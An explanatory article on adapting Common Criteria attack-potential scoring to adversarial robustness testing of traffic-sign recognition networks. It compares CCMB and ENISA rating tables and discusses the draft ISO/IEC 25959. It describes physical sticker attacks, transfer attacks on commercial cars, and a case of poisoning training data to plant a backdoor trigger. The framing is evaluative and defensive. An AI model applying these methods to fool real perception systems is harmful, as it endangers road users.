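# Adapting IT Security Evaluation Schemes to Machine-Learning Robustness Testing

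## Security evaluation and robustness measurement: the basic concepts

In an IT security evaluation, an independent laboratory studies a product's design, tests the product and attacks it before buyers rely on it. Much of the vocabulary comes from the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard to which government agencies from twelve countries contributed. Laboratories apply it to products such as operating systems, network devices and smart card chips. The outcome is a judgement that an attacker with no more than a given amount of skill, time and equipment should not be able to defeat the product's protections.

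Machine-learning researchers usually measure how well a neural network withstands manipulated inputs by altering a set of test images within some limit and reporting the percentage that the network still gets right. Standards bodies and security agencies are now trying to combine this practice with IT security evaluation, so that buyers of image-recognition systems can get roughly the same information that smart-card buyers get about their cards.

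### The running example: a traffic-sign recogniser

A camera behind a car's windscreen and a neural network that finds and names traffic signs in its images together form a perception component, the part of a system that turns sensor data into objects, signs or identities. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has used this example in its research since 2020. The BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes a processing chain in which the network's output either controls steering, brakes and accelerator directly or passes through conventional software first. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use traffic sign recognition.

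An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. The BSI gives the example of a stop sign that the network classifies as a 100 km/h speed limit. In the digital form, the attacker changes pixel values in the image file. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020) describes the usual method. The attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to push the network towards a wrong answer, and then shifts the pixels slightly that way, often over many rounds. A person may see no difference between the original and the altered image. This form is awkward to use against a moving car, because the attacker would have to alter the image between the camera and the network, and anyone who can do that probably has simpler ways to cause harm.

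A physical adversarial example is an object, typically a sticker on a traffic sign. It has to keep working after printing and capture by a camera, and through the changes of angle, distance and light that *AdvScene* (2026) lists. Attackers therefore optimise the pattern over many simulated rotations, scalings and brightness levels. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment in which two horizontal paper bars covered about 19% of a real Speed Limit 35 sign, which was photographed from four distances between 76 cm and 458 cm. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 with the defence under study. Because the experiment used only one sign at less than five metres, it provides little evidence about driving.

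Two related attacks are easy to confuse with this one. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the trained network misreads, for instance, any stop sign with a yellow note on it. In the second, an attacker projects a normal sign onto a wall, and the network correctly reads a sign that should not be there.

How much the attacker knows matters a great deal. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its defences. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's inputs and outputs, and commonly builds the sticker on a substitute model, hoping it will also fool the real one. Berghoff and colleagues call this second setting grey-box, since the attacker still needs some idea of the design and the training data. Wang and colleagues tried such transferred stickers on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and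 car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original publications had reported 51.6% on average. Yet an attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars.

One likely reason for the low rate is a memory outside the network, in which the cars keep a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, the sticker must therefore fool the network every time it could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign needs to be detected only once. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for a white-box attacker. Success rates measured on the network alone can therefore greatly overstate how well hiding attacks work against the car, and understate how well fake signs do.

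### Who does what in an evaluation

The developer builds the product and supplies design documents, test results and, where necessary, source code as evidence. The evaluator, an independent, licensed laboratory, examines and attacks the product, reaches a pass or fail verdict and justifies it in a technical report. A certification body then reviews the report and issues the certificate if it has no objection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) fixes these roles for the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and rules out self-assessment by developers.

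The user of the certificate, whom the Common Criteria call the risk owner, might be a carmaker that buys the recogniser from a supplier. The carmaker must check that the threats considered in the evaluation are the ones it faces, that its vehicles match the assumed operating environment, and that its engineers follow the developer's guidance on installation and operation. If any of these conditions is not met, it cannot rely on the evaluation result.

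The target of evaluation (TOE) is the product, or the part of it, that the evaluation covers. For the recogniser, it could be the trained network alone or the camera, network and sign memory together. The findings on commercial cars suggest that this choice could turn a fail into a pass. The Common Criteria allow either, provided nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole.

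The security target is the document that states what the TOE protects, against which threats and with which security functions, and what is assumed about its surroundings. A security target for the recogniser might list a person with a printer and access to the roadside as a threat, and assume that nobody can tamper with the camera cable. The evaluator accepts these assumptions without testing them, so whoever writes the security target can keep an unwelcome attack out of the evaluation by assuming that it cannot happen.

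A protection profile is a reusable set of security requirements for a class of products. Suppliers are easier to compare when their security targets conform to the same profile. The profiles that the EUCC recommends, as updated by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), cover products such as passports, payment terminals and tachographs, but none covers vision systems.

The verdict also depends on attack potential, a score for the effort an attack needs. A product can pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them would take a stronger attacker than the one assumed. Evaluators call these weaknesses residual vulnerabilities.

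### How machine-learning research reports robustness

A typical robustness result has four parts: a test set, a limit on the alteration, an attack and a score. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) uses GTSRB, a public collection of German traffic-sign photographs, as its test set, limits the alteration to a patch of a given size, and reports two scores for its defended networks. The networks named 80.9% to 85.7% of the signs correctly against patches that the researchers generated. The certified score, which counts only images for which a proof shows that no patch of the permitted size can cause an error, was 53.5% to 60.0%. The difference comes from images that the networks named correctly despite the generated patches but for which there is no such proof. Both scores could change with the patch size or the set of photographs, and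 the first also depends on the attack. *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, observed that research results in this field are often not comparable, so it is unclear what works under which conditions.

### Four documents that are not the same thing

For IT products, a certificate is the certification body's confirmation that a specific product has passed a laboratory's evaluation against its security target. The holder must sell exactly the product the laboratory examined, and may advertise it as certified only within the scope stated on the certificate.

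An attestation report is an auditor's opinion on whether an organisation's controls meet stated criteria. The BSI's AIC4 catalogue for AI cloud services is used to produce reports of this kind. They cover the provider's practices, such as whether it has and follows a procedure for testing its models against manipulated inputs. This information is useful, but an attestation differs from a test in which a laboratory itself tries to fool the model.

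A conformity statement declares that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements of a standard. Depending on the rules, either an outside body or the manufacturer alone issues it. Its value for the recogniser depends on what the standard requires and to whom the requirements apply. Bezombes and colleagues point out that compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 (information security management) and ISO 9001 (quality management) applies to the organisation, not to any particular system. A supplier could therefore comply with both and still ship a network that can be made to fail with a strip of paper.

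The last type of document is the informative technical report, which explains a problem and collects methods. It sets no requirements that a product could meet or fail, so a supplier who cites one is only naming a source of methods. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published several such reports on the security of AI. Bezombes and colleagues class the ETSI group responsible for them as a pre-standardisation group, whose output may later feed into binding standards.

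### Five tests of a verifiable claim

Nobody can check the claim that a recogniser is "robust against adversarial attacks", because it does not specify which part of the car it covers or what evidence would count against it. Five tests distinguish verifiable claims from claims like this one.

1. Stated scope. The claim identifies the product version, the parts covered and the conditions of use. EUCC certificates meet this by rule, since the certificate or its accompanying report must specify the boundaries of the certified product unambiguously. A robustness score usually covers a network on a fixed set of images, and a reader can easily take it for a statement about the vehicle.

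2. Stated attacker. The claim sets out what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The 12 correct readings out of 16 in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* hold for stickers made against other, fixed models, and the work leaves an attacker with direct access to the network for later. Berghoff and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows the defence, as cryptographers do, because a defence that depends on secrecy gives a false sense of safety.

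3. Repeatability by a second party. Somebody else, following the same description, should reach the same result. A published score does well here if the model, images and attack code are available. Laboratory findings do less well. The Common Criteria treat repeatability as a goal and not as an absolute property, since many of the criteria call for expert judgement; review by a certification body is meant to even out the differences.

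4. A defined refuting observation. The claim makes clear what would prove it false. For a certified image the answer is simple: one patch of the permitted size that changes the network's output. For a certificate it is less direct, because a successful attack refutes the result only if it lies within the reach of the assumed attacker. Somebody has to rate the effort before anyone knows whether the claim has fallen.

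5. A stated period of validity. An EUCC certificate normally runs for at most five years. The European Commission's 2025 amendment adds that changes which may weaken the assurance should lead to re-evaluation, and that a change in the threats can require reassessment of a product that has not changed at all. Research scores rarely carry an expiry date, although Berghoff and colleagues warn that results on robustness hold only for one version of a model and may soon be out of date.

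The following example, with invented figures, is a claim that passes all five. Version 4.2 of the recogniser, with its standard camera, detects a stop sign in at least 95 of 100 daylight approaches at up to 50 km/h, even when someone who knows the network's internals has covered up to a tenth of the sign with printed paper. The test protocol is public, and the claim lapses after two years or with the next software version. A second laboratory would refute the claim if it followed the protocol and counted 70 detections in 100 approaches.

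### Why the matter is hard

In conventional software, a vulnerability is usually a specific mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input, and the attack stops working once the developer corrects it. The Common Criteria reflect this. When a new vulnerability is found in a certified product, the developer can correct the product or rewrite the security target to exclude the problem, and a re-evaluation restores the assurance. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new edition of Part 1 of the Common Criteria, lists only revised terminology, adjustments to conformance rules and corrections as its main changes, so the general model is unchanged.

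Errors in a vision model can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code. Berghoff and colleagues explain why by counting the possible inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values of 8 bits each, takes 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2^1,204,224 different pictures. Natural photographs of traffic signs occupy a tiny part of that space, and all training examples come from that part. Elsewhere, the model's boundary between "stop" and "speed limit 100" is only roughly correct. Because the space has so many dimensions, some wrongly classified picture almost always lies a short distance from any correctly classified one. Random changes seldom produce such a picture, but an attacker can search for one efficiently. Retraining the network on the pictures an attacker has found can make it more resistant to similar ones, but it remains vulnerable to others.

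In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that reliably withstood an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Six years later *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* still describes defences without proof as routinely broken. The paper builds on a method that covers parts of the picture with masks and checks that the answer stays the same, but a mask large enough to cover a sticker can also cover the digits of a speed limit. Applied to normally trained networks, that method certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the sign images. The improved method certifies many more, but still leaves at least two images in five without a guarantee.

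This is a poor fit for rules written for flaws that somebody can fix. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, a certificate holder who finds a vulnerability within the assumed attacker's reach, and cannot remedy it, loses the certificate. Read strictly, this means that one cheap sticker that reliably fools the network could be enough to lose it. The remedy may lie outside the network, such as in the sign memory or in a comparison with other information about the road, and Berghoff and colleagues argue for combining measures at several levels for this reason. Even so, almost every current network can be fooled by some altered image, so testing only whether such an image exists does little to distinguish one network from another. It is more useful to measure how much effort a successful attack takes and how often an attack of a given strength succeeds.

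## How the Common Criteria rate the effort an attack needs

Someone with enough time and money can defeat almost any product, so an evaluator who finds a working attack has to judge how hard it was. The evaluator gives the attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes, adds them up, and compares the total with a threshold that depends on the resistance the developer has claimed. The points table is in Annex B of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's evaluators' handbook, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

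The handbook is also an ISO standard, ISO/IEC 18045, and a new edition came out in May 2026. Its foreword lists the main changes as alignment with the revised Common Criteria, updated terminology and updated work units, which are the individual steps of an evaluation (ISO, 2026). The list includes no change to the points or the rating bands. CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2024) did not change them either, since its entries for Annex B only correct cross-references. The European Commission's regulation on the EUCC, as amended in December 2025, still names the 2022 edition as the scheme's methodology.

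### The five factors

CCMB describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation. Motivation is not scored because it is hard to quantify, so the points come from five other factors. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides which attackers the product should withstand.

Elapsed time is the total time an attacker takes to discover that a weakness may exist, develop an attack and carry it out.

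Expertise means general knowledge of the technology and of ways to attack it. A layman has none. A proficient person knows the security behavior of this type of product, and an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and how to devise new attacks. The level "multiple experts" applies when different steps of an attack need experts in entirely different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

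Knowledge of the target of evaluation (TOE) means knowledge of the particular product being evaluated. Anyone can find public information, for instance on the internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within specific teams, and lets only a few individuals see critical information.

Window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies the attack takes. Some attacks need no particular opportunity, because the attacker runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough copies. Otherwise, access is easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten copies, moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and difficult if it goes beyond either of the moderate limits. "None" means that nobody can get enough access, as when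 an attack takes two weeks and the key it targets changes every week.

Equipment is standard if the attacker can readily obtain it, for example by downloading it. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire; CCMB's examples include power analysis tools and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is made to order, or subject to controlled distribution, or very expensive. An attack may need different bespoke equipment for different steps.

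| Factor | Points for each level |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 (up to one day), 1 (one week), 2 (two weeks), 4 (one month), 7 (two months), 10 (three months), 13 (four months), 15 (five months), 17 (six months), 19 (longer) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman), 3 (proficient), 6 (expert), 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0 (public), 3 (restricted), 7 (sensitive), 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unnecessary or unlimited), 1 (easy), 4 (moderate), 10 (difficult); with "none", the attack is not exploitable |
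| Equipment | 0 (standard), 4 (specialised), 7 (bespoke), 9 (multiple bespoke) |

The Common Criteria give surprisingly heavy weight to secrecy. An attack that needs critical design information gets 11 points for that alone, more than it would get for needing several kinds of expert. A developer can therefore raise a product's rating by restricting access to the design documents, whereas Berghoff and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy to defend neural networks.

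### Two worked sums

CCMB gives the example of an attacker who guesses a user's pass number at an unguarded terminal. The number has four to six digits, no digit may occur twice, and the system rejects runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth failed attempt, but the count resets after five minutes, so the attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. A layman can do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge in more than a day but less than a week, and CCMB gives the attack a total of 1.

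The example has two small errors. It omits the second point that "easy" access should add, and it treats the total as too low for any rating, although the table of bands starts "Basic" at 0. Neither error affects the outcome, because a product fails at every level if an attack scoring below 10 succeeds.

In a second example, with invented figures, a flaw in the web interface of an office router lets a visitor on the guest network take control of the router. An expert with a laptop and the public documentation needs three weeks to find the flaw and write the attack, and then one evening on the network. This scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 0 for knowledge, 1 for opportunity and 0 for equipment, for a total of 11. A proficient person might need ten weeks, for a total of 10 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 14. CCMB acknowledges that factors can substitute for one another like this and tells evaluators to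 use the less "expensive" combination, so the attack scores 11.

### From a score to a verdict

AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria family of requirements for vulnerability analysis. It has five levels, and the level specified in a product's security target determines which attackers the product must resist.

| Points for a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Attackers the product still resists | AVA_VAN levels the product can meet |
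|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | 1, 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | up to Enhanced-Basic | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | up to Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | up to High | 1 to 5 |

With its 11-point flaw, the router passes at level 2 and fails at level 3. CCMB gives the example of a product evaluated at level 5 that can be broken by an attack worth 21 points. The product fails because the attack requires a High attacker, and level 5 requires resistance to High attackers. Levels 1 and 2 have the same threshold and differ in how thoroughly the evaluator searches for weaknesses.

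A product fails if a single attack below the threshold succeeds, however many others it has withstood. The verdict therefore depends on the attack that needs the least effort among those the evaluator found and made to work. A robustness score, by contrast, hardly changes when the model misclassifies one more image.

The writer of a security target uses the same table in advance to choose a level. The writer rates every attack that must not succeed, takes the highest score and claims at least the matching resistance. If the highest-scoring attack rates as Moderate, the product needs level 4 or 5.

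The EUCC groups the five AVA_VAN levels into two assurance levels, "substantial" for levels 1 and 2 and "high" for levels 3 to 5. "High" can therefore mean resistance only to Enhanced-Basic attackers, so a buyer should look for the AVA_VAN level, which must also appear on the product's label.

### What becomes of residual vulnerabilities

If the router's developer claims only level 2, the flaw can stay in the product as a residual vulnerability. The certification body will still know about it, because the evaluator must list every exploitable and residual vulnerability in the technical report. Under the rules as corrected by CCMB in 2024, each entry must give the source of the finding, the security requirement that the attack violates, a description, and the level and points for each of the five factors. A weakness can also count as unexploitable if something in the device's surroundings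 blocks the attack, such as regular patrols that would catch anyone who spent two weeks at the device.

The points can go down after the certificate is issued. If somebody publishes a ready-made program for the router attack, a layman can run it in an evening, and the score drops from 11 to 1 although the router has not changed. The European Commission's regulation provides for a re-assessment in such cases. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the parts that the new threat affects, especially the vulnerability analysis, and reuses the results that are still valid. According to the European Commission's 2025 amendment, the certification body should withdraw the certificate if the product fails, and may issue a new one with a different scope. If the product passes, the body confirms the certificate or issues one with a later expiry date.

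### What the methodology admits about its numbers

CCMB states that the values in both tables are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting to the type of technology and the environment. An evaluation authority can also prescribe a different approach. Within the standard approach, evaluators may choose values between the listed ones. For example, an attack that uses up twenty copies of a product falls between "easy" and "moderate" and may get from 1 to 4 points.

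This latitude can change the verdict. The Enhanced-Basic band is four points wide, and the step from proficient to expert is worth three. If a second laboratory had judged that a proficient person could attack the router in three weeks, the total would have been 8, and the router would have failed at every level. The report gives the points for each factor, so the two laboratories could see where they disagree. Some of the inputs are estimates, since evaluators often don't carry out the full attack on a second copy of the product.

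Several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may together deserve a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit.

The basic model has no factor for luck, either. If an attack relies on an unlikely coincidence, the evaluator may depart from the calculated rating and justify doing so, but the table does not show how large the change should be. This is a serious gap for image recognition, where the same sticker on a sign may work the first time a vehicle approaches and fail the next.

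### Finding an attack and repeating it

An attack on a product has two phases. In the identification phase, an attacker discovers the weakness, builds the equipment and shows that the attack works. The result is a script of step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, an attacker follows the script against another copy of the product. CCMB describes both phases but gives a single score for the whole effort.

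Smartcard evaluators score each phase separately and then add the results. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) explains that they do this because people who rely on the certificates need to know how much effort an attack takes once its script is on the internet. A bank that issues millions of cards is poorly protected if the first attacker needs a year of laboratory work but later attackers need only an afternoon. Evaluators therefore assume that a different attacker carries out the exploitation and has the complete script. ENISA calls this the worst case and concedes that it's not always realistic, since rival criminal organisations may not share what they know.

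| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0/0 (under one hour), 1/3 (under one day), 2/4 (under one week), 3/6 (under one month), 5/8 (over one month), 6/10 (over four months) |
| Expertise | 0/0 (layman), 2/2 (proficient), 5/4 (expert), 7/6 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the TOE | 0/0 (public), 2/2 (restricted), 4/3 (sensitive), 6/5 (critical), 9/not practical (critical+) |
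| Access to the TOE | 0/0 (under 10 samples), 1/2 (under 30), 2/4 (under 100), 3/6 (over 100) |
| Equipment | 0/0 (none), 1/2 (standard), 3/4 (specialised), 5/6 (bespoke), 7/8 (multiple bespoke) |
| Open samples or samples with known secrets | identification only: 0 (public or not required), 2 (restricted), 5 (sensitive), 9 (critical) |

The thresholds are higher than in the general table because there are two sets of points to add. For a card to meet level 1 or 2, any successful attack must score at least 16. The threshold is 21 for level 3, 25 for level 4 and 31 for level 5. The corresponding thresholds in the general table are 10, 14, 20 and 25. ENISA names each band after the attacker the product resists, while CCMB names it after the attacker who succeeds, so ENISA's "Enhanced-Basic" band corresponds to CCMB's "Moderate".

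In an invented example, an expert uses a laser to disturb a chip at the right moment and read out a secret key. Identifying the attack takes three weeks (3 points), an expert (5), restricted documents (2), a handful of cards (0) and a specialised laser workstation (3), for a total of 13 points. To repeat it with the script, a proficient person (2) needs part of a day (3) and the same kind of workstation (4), which adds 9 points. With a total of 22, the chip meets level 3 but not level 4. The result is the same under the general table, where the total is 4 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18.

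If all cards of this type share the key, exploitation earns no points under ENISA's general rule, because the script already contains the secret. The total drops to 13, and the card fails at every level. The general table, applied as before, would still give 18. Separate scoring makes a large difference when one success can be copied with almost no effort.

### How the smartcard community adapted the table

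ENISA's document interprets the general methodology using evaluation experience and input from the smartcard industry. Besides the new points, its definitions leave less to the evaluator's judgement. Equipment is normally classed as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. An expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones to a new target, while a proficient attacker can only follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes.

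Access to the TOE replaces the window of opportunity. An attacker can buy cards and study them at home for as long as necessary, so the score depends on the number of cards instead. It also reflects chance, because the attacker needs more cards if an attack works on only some of them or destroys many. Beyond a certain number, the attack counts as not practical. With 20,000 cards produced, the limits are 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation.

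The sixth factor covers help that the laboratory gets and an attacker normally would not. Evaluators save time by using open samples, which are special cards that let them run their own test software or bypass certain protections, and samples containing secrets they already know. They calculate the score twice, once for the attack as performed, with extra points for the special samples, and once as an estimate for an attacker without them. Normally the lower score counts. A laboratory testing a sign recogniser faces much the same problem when it receives the complete neural network and an attacker would have only the car.

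Scoring time needs similar care, because an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. ENISA permits the points for attacks of over four months only if measurements support the extrapolation. For a new type of attack, the time spent inventing it counts only until a date that the certification body sets. After that date, the method is treated as established, so the same attack on the next card scores less. If the developer disputes a score and the parties cannot agree, the certification body decides.

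The European Commission's 2025 amendment made this version binding for smartcard certifications at levels 4 and 5 that began after the amendment took effect, subject to exceptions that a national authority has to approve. To be certified at those levels, a product must generally belong to one of two technical domains, smartcards or hardware devices with security boxes, or be covered by a protection profile that the regulation lists for them. Otherwise it needs an evaluation method that the authority approves for the individual case, which is allowed only exceptionally. A traffic-sign recogniser fits neither domain and none of the listed profiles, so level 3 is the highest it can practically reach for now. An attack table for image recognition was still a working draft in March 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026).

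## Adapting the attack rating to image recognition

The planned standard ISO/IEC 25959 would give evaluators a points table for image recognition, similar to the one used for smartcard chips. It is intended for products that use deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in applications such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance. The British Standards Institution, a different body from Germany's BSI, put the project proposal out for comment as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

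### Why the generic table falls short

According to the proposal, the generic table has two faults. It covers every kind of IT product and contains nothing specific to attacks on deep learning, so evaluators can't apply it to a neural network without changes or extra guidance. It also has four levels of attack potential, while laws such as the EU's Cybersecurity Act have three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high). This mismatch seems the smaller problem, since the EUCC already assigns each AVA_VAN level to "substantial" or "high".

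Evaluators must also search public sources for attacks that might work on the product, but the proposal describes how the number of papers makes this difficult. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Another 613 titles contained "poisoning attacks" and 568 contained "deep learning privacy". At 20 minutes per paper, the 2,750 alone would take one person about 23 weeks, while an entire low-assurance evaluation should take only a few months.

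These counts partly reflect how information about weaknesses is recorded, and don't show that neural networks have fifty times as many weaknesses as ordinary software. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023) point out in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* that adversarial examples have no counterpart to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so analysts have to extract the information from papers.

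With an attack rating, an evaluator could set aside any paper whose attack needs a stronger attacker than the product has to resist. Someone would still have to rate each attack. The proposal suggests that researchers could state the value of each factor when they publish an attack.

### Three tiers of risk

The proposal sketches which attacks a laboratory should look for at three levels of risk.

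When the risk is low, as in personal use that does not affect security, the laboratory concentrates on black-box attacks by people who know little about the product or deep learning. It leaves out attacks that train a model to generate the altered pattern, although many papers use this method.

The example of significant risk is an automated cashier that recognises drinks. A shopper might attach a patch to an expensive item so that the machine classifies it as a cheaper one. The laboratory concentrates on physical attacks that researchers have demonstrated in the real world and spends little time on purely digital ones.

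Driving is in the highest tier. The laboratory assumes a white-box attacker who knows the training data, the network's design and settings, and the details of any defence. It looks for methods that can break that defence or a similar one, and tries to make promising digital attacks work under realistic camera angles and lighting.

The exclusion in the lowest tier is risky because a layman who can't train a model to design a patch can still print somebody else's design from the internet. Smartcard evaluators deal with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, and the same split would make sense here.

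Even in the highest tier, a laboratory should try the low-effort attacks. A few of the transferred stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars worked, and a laboratory that tested only white-box attacks could miss such an attack and rate the product too highly.

### Where the project stands

The project reached stage 20.60, part of the preparatory stage, on 25 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC. ISO lists four more stages: committee draft, enquiry, approval and publication. In its *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked the editors for an updated working draft by 12 June and experts for comments by 31 July. It also called for further attack scenarios.

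The editors were still developing these scenarios when one of them, Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, announced a talk for 1 October at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome. The abstract, ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), also mentions large language models and AI agents, which are outside the project's scope of image recognition. A trial of the ratings on a sample product is only a possible later project. No point values have therefore been adopted yet, and there is no evidence on whether two laboratories would reach the same score with them.

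### What the new terms would do to each factor

The proposal is to refine the five factors with terms from deep-learning research: white-box or black-box access, the number of queries to the model, the computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), and how imperceptible the alteration is. It doesn't assign these terms to particular factors or give them points, so the following is one way to fit them in.

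Model access is rated under knowledge of the TOE, and the score for white-box knowledge depends on how public the model is. White-box knowledge scores 0 points if the supplier uses a freely downloadable network unchanged, but 7 if the supplier trained its own network and only one team has access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine the network's output.

An attacker might also read the weights out of a camera bought as a spare part, in which case the effort would count under time, expertise and equipment. For ordinary software, O'Donoghue (2026) similarly asks in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* whether time should include reverse engineering, so that the attacker needs no inside knowledge. He chairs a group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure chips and software.

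The number of queries matters for black-box attacks that improve a pattern by trial and error, but its effect on the score depends on how long each query takes. If an attack needs 10,000 queries and the camera sits on a workbench in front of a screen, taking one picture per second, the attack takes less than three hours and gets 0 points for time. If each query means driving past a printed sign, which takes two minutes, the same attack takes about 42 days at eight hours a day and gets 7 points. Both cases would get the same score if points were based only on the number of queries. Yamaguchi and Aoki calculate the minimum number of queries an attack needs so that the operator can set a limit below it. Such a limit can protect an online service but hardly a camera that the attacker owns.

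GPU time could count as elapsed time or as equipment. A computation of 1,000 GPU hours takes 42 days on one GPU, which adds 7 points for time. On 100 rented GPUs it takes 10 hours, which adds 0 points for time and perhaps 4 for specialised equipment. Evaluators have to use the combination with the lower total, so they would base the score on the rented GPUs. Awarding points for GPU hours as well would count the same effort twice.

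The expertise an attack requires depends largely on what software is available. Yamaguchi and Aoki compare a simple digital attack, which anyone can run from a public library, with a method for making stickers that was available only as experimental code. An attacker had to build a working program from that code. Once the sticker method is in a library, a proficient person can do what previously took an expert, and the score drops by 3.

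### Is imperceptibility a cost?

Unlike time and equipment, which are resources the attacker uses, imperceptibility is a property of the finished attack. It is also unclear whether imperceptibility should raise or lower the score. An inconspicuous pattern is harder to design, which suggests a higher score, but it is also less likely to attract attention, which makes the attack easier to carry out and suggests a lower one.

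How noticeable an attack is matters only if somebody is looking. An officer at a border gate would probably stop a traveller in brightly patterned glasses. But nobody guards a stop sign, and drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti on signs, so an attacker could fool the recogniser with plain strips of paper.

The generic table can already cover imperceptibility, because the window of opportunity includes the risk of detection. If road crews remove visible stickers within a day, the attacker has less opportunity, and the evaluator can score that under this factor. Any extra work on a disguise counts under time and expertise. Imperceptibility therefore shouldn't have points of its own. The security target should state who is likely to see the altered object and what they would do about it.

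### Two evaluators, one sticker

This example uses the generic points and invented inputs. Two evaluators rate an attack in which a printed sticker hides a stop sign from the recogniser. Evaluator A assumes the attacker needs the network's weights and the details of its defence, which the supplier keeps within one team. Evaluator B assumes the attacker trains a substitute network on public photographs and uses free attack software.

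| Factor | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | one month: 4 | one week: 1 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | sensitive: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 18 | 5 |
| Verdict | passes at levels 1 to 3 | fails at every level |

The totals differ by 13 points, and knowledge of the TOE accounts for more than half of that difference. If the supplier restricted the weights to a few individuals, A's total would be 22 and the recogniser would pass even at level 4.

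The easiest attack that works determines the rating, so the evaluators should settle most of this disagreement by making B's sticker and testing it on the product. If the sticker works, B is right. Otherwise A's rating may stand, although a better sticker made with another substitute network could still work.

A sticker that works only some of the time is difficult to rate. Suppose B's sticker hides the sign on one approach in ten and A's on nine in ten. An attacker who wants to cause an accident anywhere could put B's sticker on ten signs. If one car approaches each sign and the results are independent, the chance that at least one car misses its sign is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The extra nine stickers cost almost nothing. An attacker who wants to harm one particular driver at one junction would need A's sticker. The generic table has no entry for the success rate, so an adapted table would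 need a rule for it that depends on what the attacker wants.

Another open question is how to score knowledge in the proposal's driving tier, where the laboratory is to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the product. If the attacker has to obtain that knowledge, A's total stays at 18 points. If the attacker already has it, knowledge earns 0 points, the total drops to 11, and the recogniser passes only at levels 1 and 2.

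### Measuring the effort

Researchers have also tried to replace the evaluator's estimates with measurements. *RMF* (2024) presents a Risk Measurement Framework for neural networks in vehicles, with a road-sign case study that deals with poisoned training data rather than stickers. The researchers trained a small network without defences on German road-sign images and manipulated half of the training images to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the network give a label the attacker has chosen. Accuracy was 94% with the original data and 6% with the poisoned data.

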